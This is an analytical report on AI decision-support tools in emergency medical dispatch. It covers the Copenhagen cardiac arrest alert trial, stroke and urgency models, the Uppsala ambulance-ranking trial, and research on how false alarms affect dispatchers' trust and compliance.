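The 2.7% increase in urgent ambulance dispatches would have meant about three extra responses a day, but physicians are scarcer than ambulances. *Ethical challenges experienced by prehospital emergency personnel* reports that about a quarter of missions in Southern Denmark include a physician. If the same share applied to urgent dispatches in Copenhagen, physicians' missions would have risen by about 11%. For comparison, the single physician unit in the Danish city of Odense averages 10.5 missions a day, according to *Characteristics and causes in patients presenting with convulsions*.

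A physician sent to a false alarm cannot go to another patient at the same time. *Ischaemic Heart Disease*, an earlier study of the Odense unit, reports that 3.2% of requests went unanswered because another had come in at the same time. Ambulance crews turned the physician back on the way in 13% of calls, which shortened some needless trips.

It is hard to say how much a patient loses by going without the physician. *Association of Helicopter vs Ground Emergency Medical Transportation With 1-Year Mortality* offers a partial answer by comparing Danish patients who got the helicopter with those who went by road only because it could not fly, mostly due to bad weather. Mortality did not differ significantly between the two groups. The most critically ill did somewhat better with the helicopter, but that could also be chance. This is weak evidence that going without the physician does little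 harm on average, because losing a helicopter is not the same as losing a physician in a car.

A dispatcher who believes a false alert may also tell a caller to start CPR on someone whose heart is beating. *Does delivering chest compressions to patients who are not in cardiac arrest*, a systematic review of the resulting injuries, found only five studies, covering 1,031 patients in total. The break-even calculation below leaves out these injuries, staff time and the risk of driving fast.

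### A break-even example

Following every alert breaks even when the lives it saves equal the lives it costs:

$$54 \times b = 1{,}519 \times q \times h$$

Here *b* is the gain in survival from recognising one more arrest, *q* is the probability that a needless response leaves another seriously ill patient without a physician, and *h* is the resulting drop in that patient's chance of survival. The table shows how large *h* must be to cancel the benefit, using the Odense figure of 3.2% for *q* and an invented 10% for a busier service.

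| Gain per extra recognition (*b*) | Extra survivors from 54 arrests | Extra responses per survivor | Break-even loss (*h*) if *q* is 3.2% | Break-even loss (*h*) if *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 1.4 | 1,125 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 points | 2.7 | 563 | 5.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 8.5 points | 4.6 | 331 | 9.4 points | 3.0 points |

In the middle row, following every alert saves lives on balance unless going without a physician lowers the other patient's chance of survival by more than 5.6 percentage points, which would be a large drop for an average patient. Under the least favourable assumptions, a drop of less than one point is enough to make the policy harmful.

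Faster recognition could change the overall result. Dispatchers who followed every alert at once would also have recognised the other 600 arrests about 20 seconds sooner. If CPR also started 20 seconds sooner, each patient's chance of survival would rise by about 0.45 percentage points. This assumes that each minute without CPR removes a tenth of the patient's remaining chance, which is one reading of the estimate that Farquharson and colleagues cite. Across the 600 patients, the gain would be another 2.7 survivors, as many as in the middle row of the table.

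So dispatchers arguably wasted good advice. An alert that is probably wrong can still be worth following, because an unnecessary trip usually does much less harm than a missed cardiac arrest. Emergency services accept this reasoning elsewhere. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers*, a Finnish study, calls some over-response necessary in conditions such as cardiac arrest, but warns that too much of it ties up units.

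The dispatchers may also have been sensible to discount weak advice. A dispatcher who had questioned the caller, concluded that the patient was not in arrest and stuck to that view against an alert would have been right about 28 times in 29. Under the trial's protocol, dispatchers were to respond to alerts by sending vehicles, but Viereck and colleagues found that 90.8% of unrecognised arrests still got an ambulance at the highest priority. A dispatcher who added a physician because of the alert, but did not believe it enough to start CPR, would have used most of the extra resources for little of the benefit.

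Doubting an alert and declining to act on it are different decisions. The dispatchers had good reason to doubt the alerts, but following them anyway would probably have saved a few lives over the 16 months, though only if it led to CPR. The evidence on *q* and *h* is too thin to be confident of this. A dispatcher could hardly have worked this out during a call, and a service that wants staff to act on a 3% chance needs to tell them so.

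### Fewer alerts, or alerts at a different moment

The simplest way to reduce false alerts is to raise the model's threshold. M3 India's *Machine learning can support dispatchers* (2021), a digest of a Swedish study, describes a cardiac arrest model with several threshold settings. But a higher threshold can also make a model miss many more true cases. In *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records*, a model that predicts which hospital inpatients will fall had a positive predictive value of 15.9% at a low threshold and 80.9% at a high one, but its sensitivity dropped from 67% to about 16%.

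The effect of raising the threshold for the Copenhagen alerts depends on how many of the 54 cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed would still trigger an alert. If a higher threshold halved the 1,519 new false alerts and lost a quarter of those arrests, extra responses per arrest found would fall from 28 to 19, and one new alert in 20 would be correct. If it halved the false alerts but also lost half of the arrests, the ratio would stay at 28 and the service would find fewer arrests. The second outcome is a real possibility because the model's confidence may also be lowest on the calls that dispatchers find hard.

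Another option is to show an alert only if the dispatcher has not already acted. Of the trial's alerts, this would remove those for 600 of the 654 arrests, which dispatchers recognised themselves, and 2,764 of the 4,283 false ones. Dispatchers would be interrupted 68% less often, but the share of displayed alerts that were right would drop from 13% to 3.4%, because the filter removes nearly all the correct ones. Finding each extra arrest would still take 28 responses, and waiting to see whether the dispatcher acts would use up some of the 20-second lead.

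Changing the action that an alert prompts would affect the calculation more. If an alert asked the dispatcher to check the patient's breathing again, and each check took 15 seconds, 28 false alerts would take seven minutes of questioning instead of 28 physician trips. But the second check would have to get a better answer than the first. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers had already brought up breathing in 93% of the flagged arrests they then missed.

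## Cardiac arrest and stroke models since the Copenhagen trial

The Copenhagen trial tested one model at one centre, so an unusually weak model or unusually good dispatchers might partly explain its result. Researchers in several countries have since tested other models for cardiac arrest, stroke and general urgency, almost always on calls that had already ended. Their results suggest that Copenhagen's model and dispatchers were fairly typical. It is much harder to tell whether dispatchers elsewhere would act on an alert.

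### Cardiac arrest calls in Sweden

*Race against time*, Byrsell's doctoral thesis (2024), summarises the closest parallel, a Swedish study from 2021. The study's model recognised 86% of 851 cardiac arrests, and the dispatchers who had taken the calls recognised 84%. The median time to recognition was 72 seconds for the model and 94 seconds for the dispatchers. The model recognised 36% of the arrests within a minute, compared with 25% for the dispatchers.

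*BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table* (2024), part of an evidence review by the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), gives more detailed counts. The model and the dispatchers both recognised 677 of the arrests and both missed 84. The model alone recognised 52, and the dispatchers alone recognised 38. If the dispatchers had followed every correct alert and still recognised the 38 arrests the model missed, they would have recognised 90% of the arrests, a gain of six percentage points.

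By those counts, the Swedish model detected 95% of the arrests that dispatchers had recognised but only 52 (38%) of the 136 they had missed. If its errors had been unrelated to the dispatchers' errors, it would have found about 117 of the missed arrests. In the Copenhagen recordings from 2014, the corresponding detection rates were 98% and 46%.

The same calls probably mislead both the Copenhagen model and dispatchers. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report that, among the arrests the model missed, the caller presented a different condition in 31%, the caller described normal breathing in 28%, and there was a language barrier in 23%. All three also make arrests hard for dispatchers to recognise. A model might do better on such calls if it used something other than words. Researchers in Rennes, France, tried to detect arrests in 820 calls from the sound of the caller's voice, such as its pace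 and breaks. Their best model gave an arrest a higher score than a non-arrest about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak to use alone, but it might help when combined with a transcript.

ILCOR gives no positive predictive value for the Swedish model. The test included 85,205 calls that did not involve cardiac arrest, so if the model had the same specificity as the Copenhagen model, about a quarter of its alerts would have been correct.

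### Stroke calls in Denmark and Norway

Stroke leaves more room for improvement because call-takers miss many cases, and treatment works best within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms. Wenstrup and colleagues tested their model on 344,030 calls made to Copenhagen's medical helpline in 2021, of which 757 concerned a stroke. The model detected about 78 more strokes than the call-takers had, with about 500 fewer false alarms. With a lower threshold, it could have detected around 73% of strokes, and its alerts would still have been correct more often than the call-takers' suspicions.

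This result is better than that of the Copenhagen cardiac arrest model, whose alerts were correct much less often than dispatchers' own suspicions. But the test may have overstated the stroke model's performance. The researchers excluded calls in which the call-taker had recorded no diagnostic category, because they could not score the call-taker on them. These calls included 679 strokes, almost as many as in the main test, and the model detected only 48% of them. Its sensitivity across both sets was about 56%.

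The test may also have understated the call-takers' performance. Wenstrup and colleagues counted a stroke as detected only if the call-taker chose the stroke category and sent an ambulance at the appropriate level. The Norwegian study *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators' sensitivity for stroke was 63.4% when judged by the codes they had entered, but 76.8% under a method that did not rely on the codes alone. That 13-point difference is larger than the Danish model's 10-point lead. The two services differ, so the Norwegian figures do not show that the lead would disappear, but some of it could come from how Wenstrup and colleagues scored the call-takers.

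Iversen and colleagues also built a stroke model for the emergency line in Bergen. It combines the call transcript with the patient's hospital history and prescriptions, which operators cannot readily see during a call. The researchers deliberately collected stroke calls for testing, so 23% of the 2,980 test calls were strokes, which inflates the positive predictive value. Each year, Bergen handles about 56,000 emergency calls, and its operators are the first to assess roughly 415 stroke patients. At that base rate, only about 3% of the model's alerts would be correct, and the centre would get around 31 false alerts a day. The researchers had not yet tuned the threshold, so a later version could do much better.

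| Study | Calls tested | Base rate in the test | Sensitivity, model | Sensitivity, staff | PPV, model | PPV, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest, Sweden (Byrsell; ILCOR) | 86,056 | 1.0% | 86% | 84% | Not given | Not given |
| Stroke, Copenhagen helpline (Wenstrup and colleagues) | 344,030 | 0.22% | 63.0% | 52.7% | 24.9% | 17.1% |
| Stroke, Bergen (Iversen and colleagues) | 2,980 | 23% | 80.6% | Not compared | 54.1% | Not compared |

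In the most useful part of the Bergen study, Iversen and colleagues examined 14 strokes that operators had missed. The model detected six of them from the audio alone and nine when it also had medical records. It also wrongly flagged 32 of 41 calls in which operators had wrongly suspected a stroke, compared with about 20% of non-stroke calls in general, so it was more likely to err on calls that operators had also misjudged. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from such small groups. Still, the three extra strokes detected with medical records are a hint that a model may add more when it has information the operator lacks than when it has only the same conversation.

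### Models that judge urgency

Models that rate general urgency have a mixed record. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since January 2021. In Singapore, a model chose the correct urgency level out of three for 60.8% of patients, compared with 47.6% for call-centre staff. It overrated urgency less often (31.1% against 45.7%) but underrated it, the more dangerous error, slightly more often (8.1% against 6.7%). In Taiwan, a model that predicted severe injury in road accidents was right in 75.0% of calls, compared with 76.8% for dispatchers.

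Eleven of the 18 studies developed a new model and tested it on past data. None of these tested the model on independent data, such as data from another service. None checked its calibration either, meaning whether events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. Lee and colleagues rated all 11 at high risk of bias.

### Why a better score may not help

All these comparisons pit a model working alone against a dispatcher working alone. In real use, the dispatcher hears the call and sees the alert, so the result depends on how the two combine. Suppose that dispatchers recognise *D* arrests unaided, and that the model detects *N* arrests that they would miss. *L* is the number that dispatchers would recognise and the model would not. If dispatchers act on a share *c* of the new alerts, and abandon a share *w* of their own correct suspicions because the model shows nothing, the number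 they recognise with the model is

$$D + cN - wL$$

The gain from using the model is therefore *cN* − *wL*, whereas a study on recordings reports *N* − *L*, the model's lead over the dispatchers. In Sweden that lead was only 14 arrests (52 − 38), so the model looked barely better than the dispatchers, although it could have helped with up to 52.

The model's lead over dispatchers can be misleading, as an example with invented figures shows. Out of 1,000 cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognise 800 on their own. They act on half of the alerts for arrests they had missed, and abandon one in 20 of the correct suspicions for which the model gives no alert.

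| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected among the 800 that dispatchers recognise | 780 | 620 |
| Detected among the 200 that dispatchers miss (*N*) | 120 | 180 |
| Model's sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Gained from new alerts (*cN*) | 60 | 90 |
| Lost when the model shows nothing (*wL*) | 1 | 9 |
| Recognised by dispatchers using the model | 859 | 881 |

Of two hypothetical models, A outperforms dispatchers by ten percentage points on recorded calls and B only matches them. B would still help more in use, because it is good at the calls dispatchers find hard. The real models resemble A, in that they detect most of the cases dispatchers already detect and do worst on the calls where dispatchers need help.

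Tests on recordings cannot measure *c* or *w*, because no dispatcher sees an alert. The losses in the table are a form of automation bias, in which people follow an aid when it is wrong or miss what it fails to flag. These losses could be larger than one in 20, which would matter a good deal with a model like B.

Studies often do not report even *N*. Wenstrup and colleagues' totals are compatible with anywhere from 78 to 358 strokes that only the model detected, depending on how many strokes both it and the call-takers detected. The researchers also simulated call-takers who followed fixed rules, such as switching to "stroke" whenever the model suspected one, which amounts to setting *c* to 1. They found the results encouraging but stressed that a service could not in practice use a fixed rule to overrule its call-takers.

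Other researchers have been less careful to distinguish a model's accuracy on recordings from its effect on call-takers. In *Artificial intelligence in Emergency Medical Services dispatching*, Scholz, Collatz-Christensen and colleagues (2022) projected the benefits of speech software for stroke patients in Copenhagen, starting from the claim that the software can increase recognition of cardiac arrest by 16%. That figure matches the model's relative lead on the 2014 recordings, but the trial had shown a far smaller and statistically uncertain gain 16 months earlier. The review *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls* describes the Danish stroke model as having "improved" sensitivity from 52.7% to 63.0%, although no call-taker had used it. Wenstrup and colleagues themselves cite the trial to support the view that real-time feedback can improve recognition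 of cardiac arrest.

### The missing live tests

Only two of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed measured what dispatchers did with AI advice on real calls. One is the Copenhagen trial. The other is *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), in which Swedish dispatch nurses received risk scores for lower-priority patients when ambulances were short. The remaining 16 are the 11 model-development studies, three that used simulated calls or scenarios, and two that checked a cardiac arrest model's accuracy after the fact. Lee and colleagues describe the last two as following real-world implementation, but Byrsell presents the Swedish one as a test of whether such a model *could* support dispatchers.

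Reviews of cardiac arrest alone also found few relevant studies. Six of the 62 studies that Juul Grabmayr and colleagues collected tested machine learning, and only one of those six, the Copenhagen trial, measured whether dispatchers recognised more arrests. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* includes only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response.

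So the published research up to August 2026 appears to contain no second live test of AI advice on cardiac arrest, and none on stroke. Lee and colleagues excluded preprints and conference papers, and their list lacks both stroke studies described above. They may therefore have missed a small trial, though a large one would be harder to overlook.

Two of the 18 studies used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but neither did so during real calls. In one, GPT-4o mini picked the most urgent request from each set of four ambulance requests. It agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% of the time when the paramedics were unanimous. In the other, *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), language models played both the caller and the dispatcher. Four physicians rated 100 of the resulting conversations and found that the simulated dispatcher gave appropriate advice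 in 91%. Newer models would probably score higher on both tasks, but neither study put an alert in front of a working dispatcher, so higher scores would not help estimate *c* or *w*.

There is better evidence that dispatchers improve when their whole procedure changes. Byrsell's thesis compares Swedish dispatchers before and after they received training and a new decision support system called STEP, which does not use AI. Dispatchers recognised 92% of the arrests that were recognisable from the call, up from 85%. Callers gave chest compressions under instruction in 75% of all arrests, up from 61%, and the median time to the first compression fell from 240 to 200 seconds. However, ambulances were dispatched 22 seconds later than before. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report that recognition rose from 82% to 93% after a Danish service trained dispatchers to follow their existing protocol on every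 call and added pop-up reminders.

Neither study was randomised, and other changes over the same period may explain part of the gains. Still, the gains are much larger than the difference in the Copenhagen trial. One plausible reason is that the Swedish and Danish dispatchers had more practice, since they used the new procedure routinely, whereas those in the trial seldom saw an alert.

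## Risk scores for the next free ambulance in Uppsala

The other live trial, by Spangler and colleagues, tested software for choosing who gets the next free ambulance in two Swedish regions, Uppsala and Västmanland. Patients there with less urgent problems sometimes wait because no ambulance is free. When one became available, the software marked the waiting patient it rated most at risk, and staff usually sent the ambulance to that patient.

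At the two centres, nurses answer the calls and set the priorities, and an ambulance dispatcher assigns the vehicles. Calls with priority 1A or 1B get an ambulance with lights and sirens. Priority 2A calls are urgent but not emergencies, and 2B patients can wait if ambulances are scarce. The centres usually hold one ambulance back for the next priority 1 call, so most patients in the queue are 2A or 2B.

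### How the score works

The Uppsala ambulance service built the software in a project from 2017 to 2020, funded by the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova. According to Vinnova's project page, *EMDAI*, poor data delayed the project, and studies of how the centre worked led the team to redesign the tool.

In *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019) trained the models on 24,608 patients from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on 13,595 from 2018. The models use the patient's age and sex, the time of the call, the distance to the nearest emergency department, any earlier contacts with the centre, and what the nurse has recorded, but not the call audio. The nurses' existing decision support system has 59 categories of complaint and 1,592 possible combinations of question and answer. It also recommends a priority, which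 the models use too.

Separate models predicted three outcomes: admission to hospital, critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), and death within two days. Each model consists of a series of small decision trees, in which every new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. About half of the patients were admitted but only 1.2% died within two days, so the raw probabilities are hard to compare. The researchers therefore converted each set of predictions to a common scale, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, applied a log transformation, and took the average:

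$$\text{score} = \frac{z_{\text{admission}} + z_{\text{critical care}} + z_{\text{death}}}{3}$$

They gave the outcomes equal weight because nobody knows how much each should count. Averaging should also reduce the influence of quirks in any one outcome. Admission, for instance, partly reflects a hospital's habits.

The researchers compared the score with the nurses' priorities and with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, temperature and breathing rate. Someone must be at the patient's side to measure these, so NEWS is not available during a call. The table gives the c-index, the probability that a patient who had the outcome ranked above one who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5.

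| Outcome | Nurses' priority | Risk score from call data | NEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Critical care | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Death within two days | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the nurses. There are only four priority levels, so many pairs of patients tie, which pulls the c-index towards 0.5. Nurses also set priorities partly by what the ambulance crew can do for the patient. Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs an ambulance at once but may need little hospital care afterwards. If the service had set priorities by the score alone, the share of 2B patients who went on to critical care would have fallen from 4.4% to 1.0%, but the share who needed treatment from the ambulance crew would have risen from 60.5% to 75.0%.

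For the trial, the researchers switched to outcomes that better reflect the need for an ambulance. The new score combined four predictions. An abnormal first assessment by the crew (of airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness) had a weight of 4, and transport to hospital with lights and sirens had a weight of 2. The other two, each with a weight of 1, were treatment by the crew, and hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days. The models were also given the words in the nurses' free-text notes.

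### Two patients and one ambulance

Suppose two patients are waiting. Patient A is 45, has a painful ankle that may be broken, and has priority 2A. Patient B is 84, feverish and weak, and has priority 2B. The probabilities below are invented, and the calculation averages them without rescaling.

| Predicted outcome | Weight | Patient A (2A) | Patient B (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal first assessment | 4 | 10% | 30% |
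| Transport with lights and sirens | 2 | 4% | 8% |
| Treatment by the crew | 1 | 80% | 60% |
| Admission or death | 1 | 30% | 70% |
| Weighted average | | 20% | 33% |

A goes first by formal priority, but the software marks B. In the trial, the model tended to rank older patients with general complaints, and those with fever or difficulty breathing, higher than staff did.

In the 2018 data, 4.7% of 2A patients and 4.4% of 2B patients needed critical care. The difference between the two levels barely predicted that need, so going against the formal priorities is less risky than it may seem. The ambulance dispatcher may still have a good reason to choose patient A, because A's pain affects the score only by making treatment more likely, and the nurse who took the call may think it should count for more.

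The trial judged such choices by the patients' first NEWS values, which the crews usually measured on arrival. If B had a NEWS of 5 and A had a NEWS of 1, sending the ambulance to B counted as correct. If their values were equal, either choice counted as correct.

### What staff saw in the trial

The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024, with the second centre joining in June 2024. When an ambulance became free and at least two eligible adults were waiting, the ambulance dispatcher selected them on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. Dispatchers were supposed to leave out cases where something else would decide who got the ambulance, such as the patients' locations or a patient lying outdoors in the cold.

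The server then randomly assigned the comparison to one of two groups. In the intervention group, a marker appeared next to the patient with the highest score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was lower. In the control group, the software calculated and stored the scores but displayed nothing. Before deciding, the ambulance dispatcher in both groups talked to the nurses who had taken the calls. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)*, staff were "encouraged but not required to comply" with the ranking.

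The analysis covers 1,245 comparisons involving 2,764 patients.

| | Score shown (660 comparisons) | Score hidden (585 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance went first to the patient with the highest NEWS | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| Ambulance went first to the patient with the highest risk score | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 96 seconds | 202 seconds |
| Median dispatch time for the patient sent an ambulance first | 29 minutes | 32 minutes |

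The main result, the one for NEWS, corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.28 (95% interval 1.00 to 1.63, P = 0.047). At the control group's success rate, that interval runs from no gain to a gain of about 10.6 percentage points.

The gain of 5.8 points nearly doubled the margin by which staff beat random choice. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, because most comparisons involved only two patients and ties counted as correct. Staff without the scores beat that rate by 6.8 points, and staff who saw the scores beat it by 12.6.

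### How much the advice changed

Unlike the Copenhagen researchers, Spangler and colleagues reported how often staff followed the advice. Staff sent the ambulance to the top-scored patient in 80.9% of cases with the scores displayed and 54.0% in the control group, so the display changed about 27 choices in every 100. If it never turned staff away from the top-scored patient, it changed their minds in about 58% of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen someone else. This corresponds to *c*, the share of new alerts that dispatchers act on.

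Those 27 changed choices led to only about six more correct choices. Some corrected a mistake, some introduced one, and others made no difference because the patients tied on NEWS. The advice strongly influenced staff, but the model was not accurate enough for this to help much. In the trial data, its c-index ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across the outcomes it predicted.

The researchers estimate that staff would have been correct 72.2% of the time if they had always followed the ranking. Staff overrode it in 19.1% of comparisons, and in those cases the marked patient would have been a correct choice about 20 percentage points more often than the patient they picked. Some of these overrides may still have been sensible, because NEWS leaves out pain and many other things a nurse might hear about on the phone. Spangler and colleagues conclude that services need to understand how to build trust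 in such tools. In this trial, though, perfect compliance would have raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and the ranking would still have been wrong in 27.8% of comparisons, so there is more to gain from improving the model than from improving compliance.

Staff seem to have made little use of the markers' colours. They followed 81.7% of red markers and 80.3% of orange ones, although the marked patient had the highest NEWS in 78.5% of red cases and only 67.4% of orange ones.

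The researchers found no clear change in compliance over time. Their central estimate is that the odds of following the ranking fell by 2% a month, which would be a drop of about 60% over the whole trial. The confidence interval just includes no change (P = 0.07), so the decline could be due to chance, but the trial does not rule out that staff gradually lost interest.

### Weaknesses of the trial

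The result is barely statistically significant. The researchers filled in missing vital signs with several sets of plausible values, and they warn that changing the random seed for this step can change whether the result is significant. They had planned for 1,500 comparisons but stopped early because one of them needed the trial for a doctoral thesis. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias, worse than the "some concerns" they give the Copenhagen trial.

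Staff may have tried to get around the randomisation. The software kept the same patients in the same group if someone repeated a comparison, but adding another patient could lead to a new random assignment. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons that had not led to an ambulance before staff compared the same patients again, and 200 of these had started in the control group. If staff mostly repeated the difficult comparisons, the control group lost difficult cases, which would make the scores look less useful than they were. But nobody knows why staff repeated them. If they did it to see the scores, they wanted the advice, which would suggest that they didn't distrust software in general.

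NEWS also has some limits as the yardstick. The researchers chose it partly because it is independent of the outcomes the models were trained to predict, and the crews who measured it did not know which group a patient was in. However, the researchers had set the 4:2:1:1 weights to make the risk score behave like NEWS. Nobody had asked staff in the control group to choose by NEWS, so the trial partly measured how well people matched a target the software had been tuned to. Sending an ambulance to the patient with the worse vital signs also does not by itself show that anyone recovered better, and the trial did not compare survival between the groups.

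Nurses answer the calls at both centres, whereas dispatchers in most of Sweden have varied backgrounds, according to *Stay Calm and Pick Up Signs to Understand the Cause*. Spangler and colleagues expect a similarly accurate tool to help less highly trained staff more, but they did not test this.

### A ranking compared with an alarm

An alarm such as the Copenhagen alert interrupts a dispatcher who is busy with something else, and it concerns a question the dispatcher may already have settled. The Uppsala ranking appeared only on request, when the ambulance dispatcher had a decision to make, and it showed an action the dispatcher could take immediately. This may be why staff followed it so often and reached a decision in about half the time. However, the researchers did not plan the timing analysis in advance, and quicker decisions could also mean that staff thought less about them.

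Two hospital studies fit the idea that advice works better when it bears on a decision someone is about to make. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes a Dutch trial in which internal medicine specialists assessing emergency department patients saw a score for the risk of dying within 31 days, based on blood tests and demographic data. The score had a c-index of 0.84, well above that of the Uppsala models, but it changed the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients. The risk of dying does not indicate what a doctor should do next. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of software that advised nurses while they were deciding how urgently each patient needed care. With the software, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

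But the Copenhagen and Uppsala trials differ in other ways that could explain the results equally well. One is how much reason staff had to trust the advice. Copenhagen dispatchers who still doubted an alert after questioning the caller were right about 28 times in 29, whereas when Uppsala staff disagreed with the ranking, following the ranking was usually the better choice. Both groups may have given the advice roughly the weight it deserved.

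The consequences of following wrong advice also differed. In Uppsala, one ambulance was going to one of the waiting patients regardless, so a wrong ranking used no extra vehicles, although it could leave a sicker patient waiting. A false alert in Copenhagen could tie up an ambulance and a physician. The Uppsala software may also have used information that no single member of staff had, because it compared records from calls that different nurses might have taken. The Copenhagen model worked from the same conversation that the dispatcher heard.

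The Uppsala trial shows that dispatch staff will change their decisions on a model's advice, even when the model is only moderately accurate. It does not show whether the form of the advice was the reason. A service could test this by giving all its staff the same risk scores, but showing the scores automatically in some comparisons and only on request in others.

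## How false alarms and missing explanations affect dispatchers' trust

Staff in Uppsala followed the software's ranking about four times in five. There is little evidence that low trust explains the result of the Copenhagen trial, although it would have been a reasonable response to alerts that were mostly false. Accounts of the trial often assume that dispatchers there, unlike the Uppsala staff, saw the alerts but did not trust them. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) suggested this after an ethical assessment of the Copenhagen system, and later papers have repeated it.

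### An ethical assessment of the Copenhagen system

About 30 people with backgrounds in medicine, computer science, law, ethics and social science assessed the software using Z-Inspection, a procedure for applying the European Commission's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI to a particular system. They worked through scenarios of dispatchers using the software and described possible problems in their own words. Four working groups then matched these problems to the principles in the guidelines and merged their results at a joint workshop, producing a list of ten ethical issues and nine trade-offs.

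The assessors were only partly independent. Zicari and colleagues call their work a self-assessment. Outside experts carried it out with the trial's leaders, and Blomberg and Christensen co-wrote the paper. To avoid conflicts of interest, the team had no contact with Corti, so it never saw in detail how the model worked. It learned about the dispatchers largely from the trial's leaders. *To explain or not to explain*, which draws on the same four online workshops, lists researchers and practitioners from several fields as participants, but no dispatchers.

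The assessors suggested several reasons why the alerts had not helped, but wrote that these still needed checking. Dispatchers might have distrusted the alerts, perhaps because so many were false, or paid them too little attention. They might also have seen the software as a way to expose their mistakes, in which case it would have mattered how managers introduced it. The trial's leaders told the assessors that they had not compared individual dispatchers' performance, partly to avoid jeopardising the staff's cooperation.

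To prepare staff, the lead researcher presented the system at four staff meetings, each with an hour of training, and was available at the centre during a pilot month in which the software showed every alert. Dispatchers also attended workshops on the design of the alert, although the assessment states elsewhere that they had no part in designing the system. Both statements could be true if dispatchers influenced the display but not the model. The assessors wondered whether dispatchers had helped to design an alert that was too easy to ignore. They had no evidence for this, but if it is true, involving staff in design may not be enough to solve the problem of trust.

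The model also missed more arrests when the caller was away from the patient, had a heavy dialect or did not speak Danish. It had learned only from Danish, but dispatchers sometimes speak English or German too. Zicari and colleagues recommended either training it on more varied calls or notifying dispatchers when they had a type of call it handled badly.

Concern about false alarms had already affected the model's design. An earlier version also used background sounds, which can include a patient's gasping, but passing buses and chairs scraping on the floor triggered false alarms. The developers therefore limited the model to words, although some of the discarded sounds were good signs of cardiac arrest. They still preferred too many alerts to too few, because they considered a missed arrest much worse than a false alarm. The assessors found no justification for the exact balance the developers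 chose between the two.

### What it means to trust an alert

In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it would help. They identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They argued that designers often cause these alarms by setting a threshold without considering how rare the condition they want to detect is.

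Trust is one possible link between false alarms and disuse. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. But trust is only one influence on behaviour. A dispatcher who ignores an alert may still trust the system but have no time to use it, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Blomberg and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians called decision support tools useful but seldom used them.

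Lee and See want people's trust to match what a system can do, which they call calibration. Trust can be too high or too low. It should also vary with the situation, so a dispatcher might sensibly trust the Copenhagen model more when a Danish speaker is calling from the patient's side than when an English speaker is calling from another room. The alert looked the same in both cases, so it didn't help dispatchers adjust their trust.

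In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when a warning appears, and reliance, which Meyer defines more narrowly than usual, means not acting when there is no warning. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed events should reduce reliance, but some experiments have found that false alarms reduce both.

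The Copenhagen trial could test only compliance, because half the alerts were suppressed and dispatchers could infer nothing from the absence of one. In daily use, they could begin to rely on the absence of an alert as a sign that a call is not a cardiac arrest. At the trial's accuracy, 99.9% of calls without an alert are not arrests, but neither are 99.3% of all calls, and the model gives no alert for 15% of arrests. If dispatchers became less vigilant when there was no alert, patients whose callers have heavy dialects would be at particular risk.

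### How people respond when many alarms are false

Laboratory experiments give fairly consistent evidence that people answer fewer alarms when more of them are false. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to this share, answering about half of the alarms if half were true. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

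Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they are true, is usually a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 18% of alarms are true and a person answers a random 18% of them, they miss 82% of the real events, and most of the alarms they answer are still false. They should answer every alarm if an 18% chance of a real event is worth acting on, and otherwise answer none.

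People answer more alarms when they can check them first. For *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (2014), Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek ran four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, using alarms that were correct between 10% and 90% of the time. In the first experiment, students had no way to check an alarm before responding, and most of them left many alarms unanswered when half or fewer were correct. In the second, participants could compare each alarm with other data, and far fewer alarms went unanswered. Making the check more laborious did not remove this benefit, but adding another task affected it.

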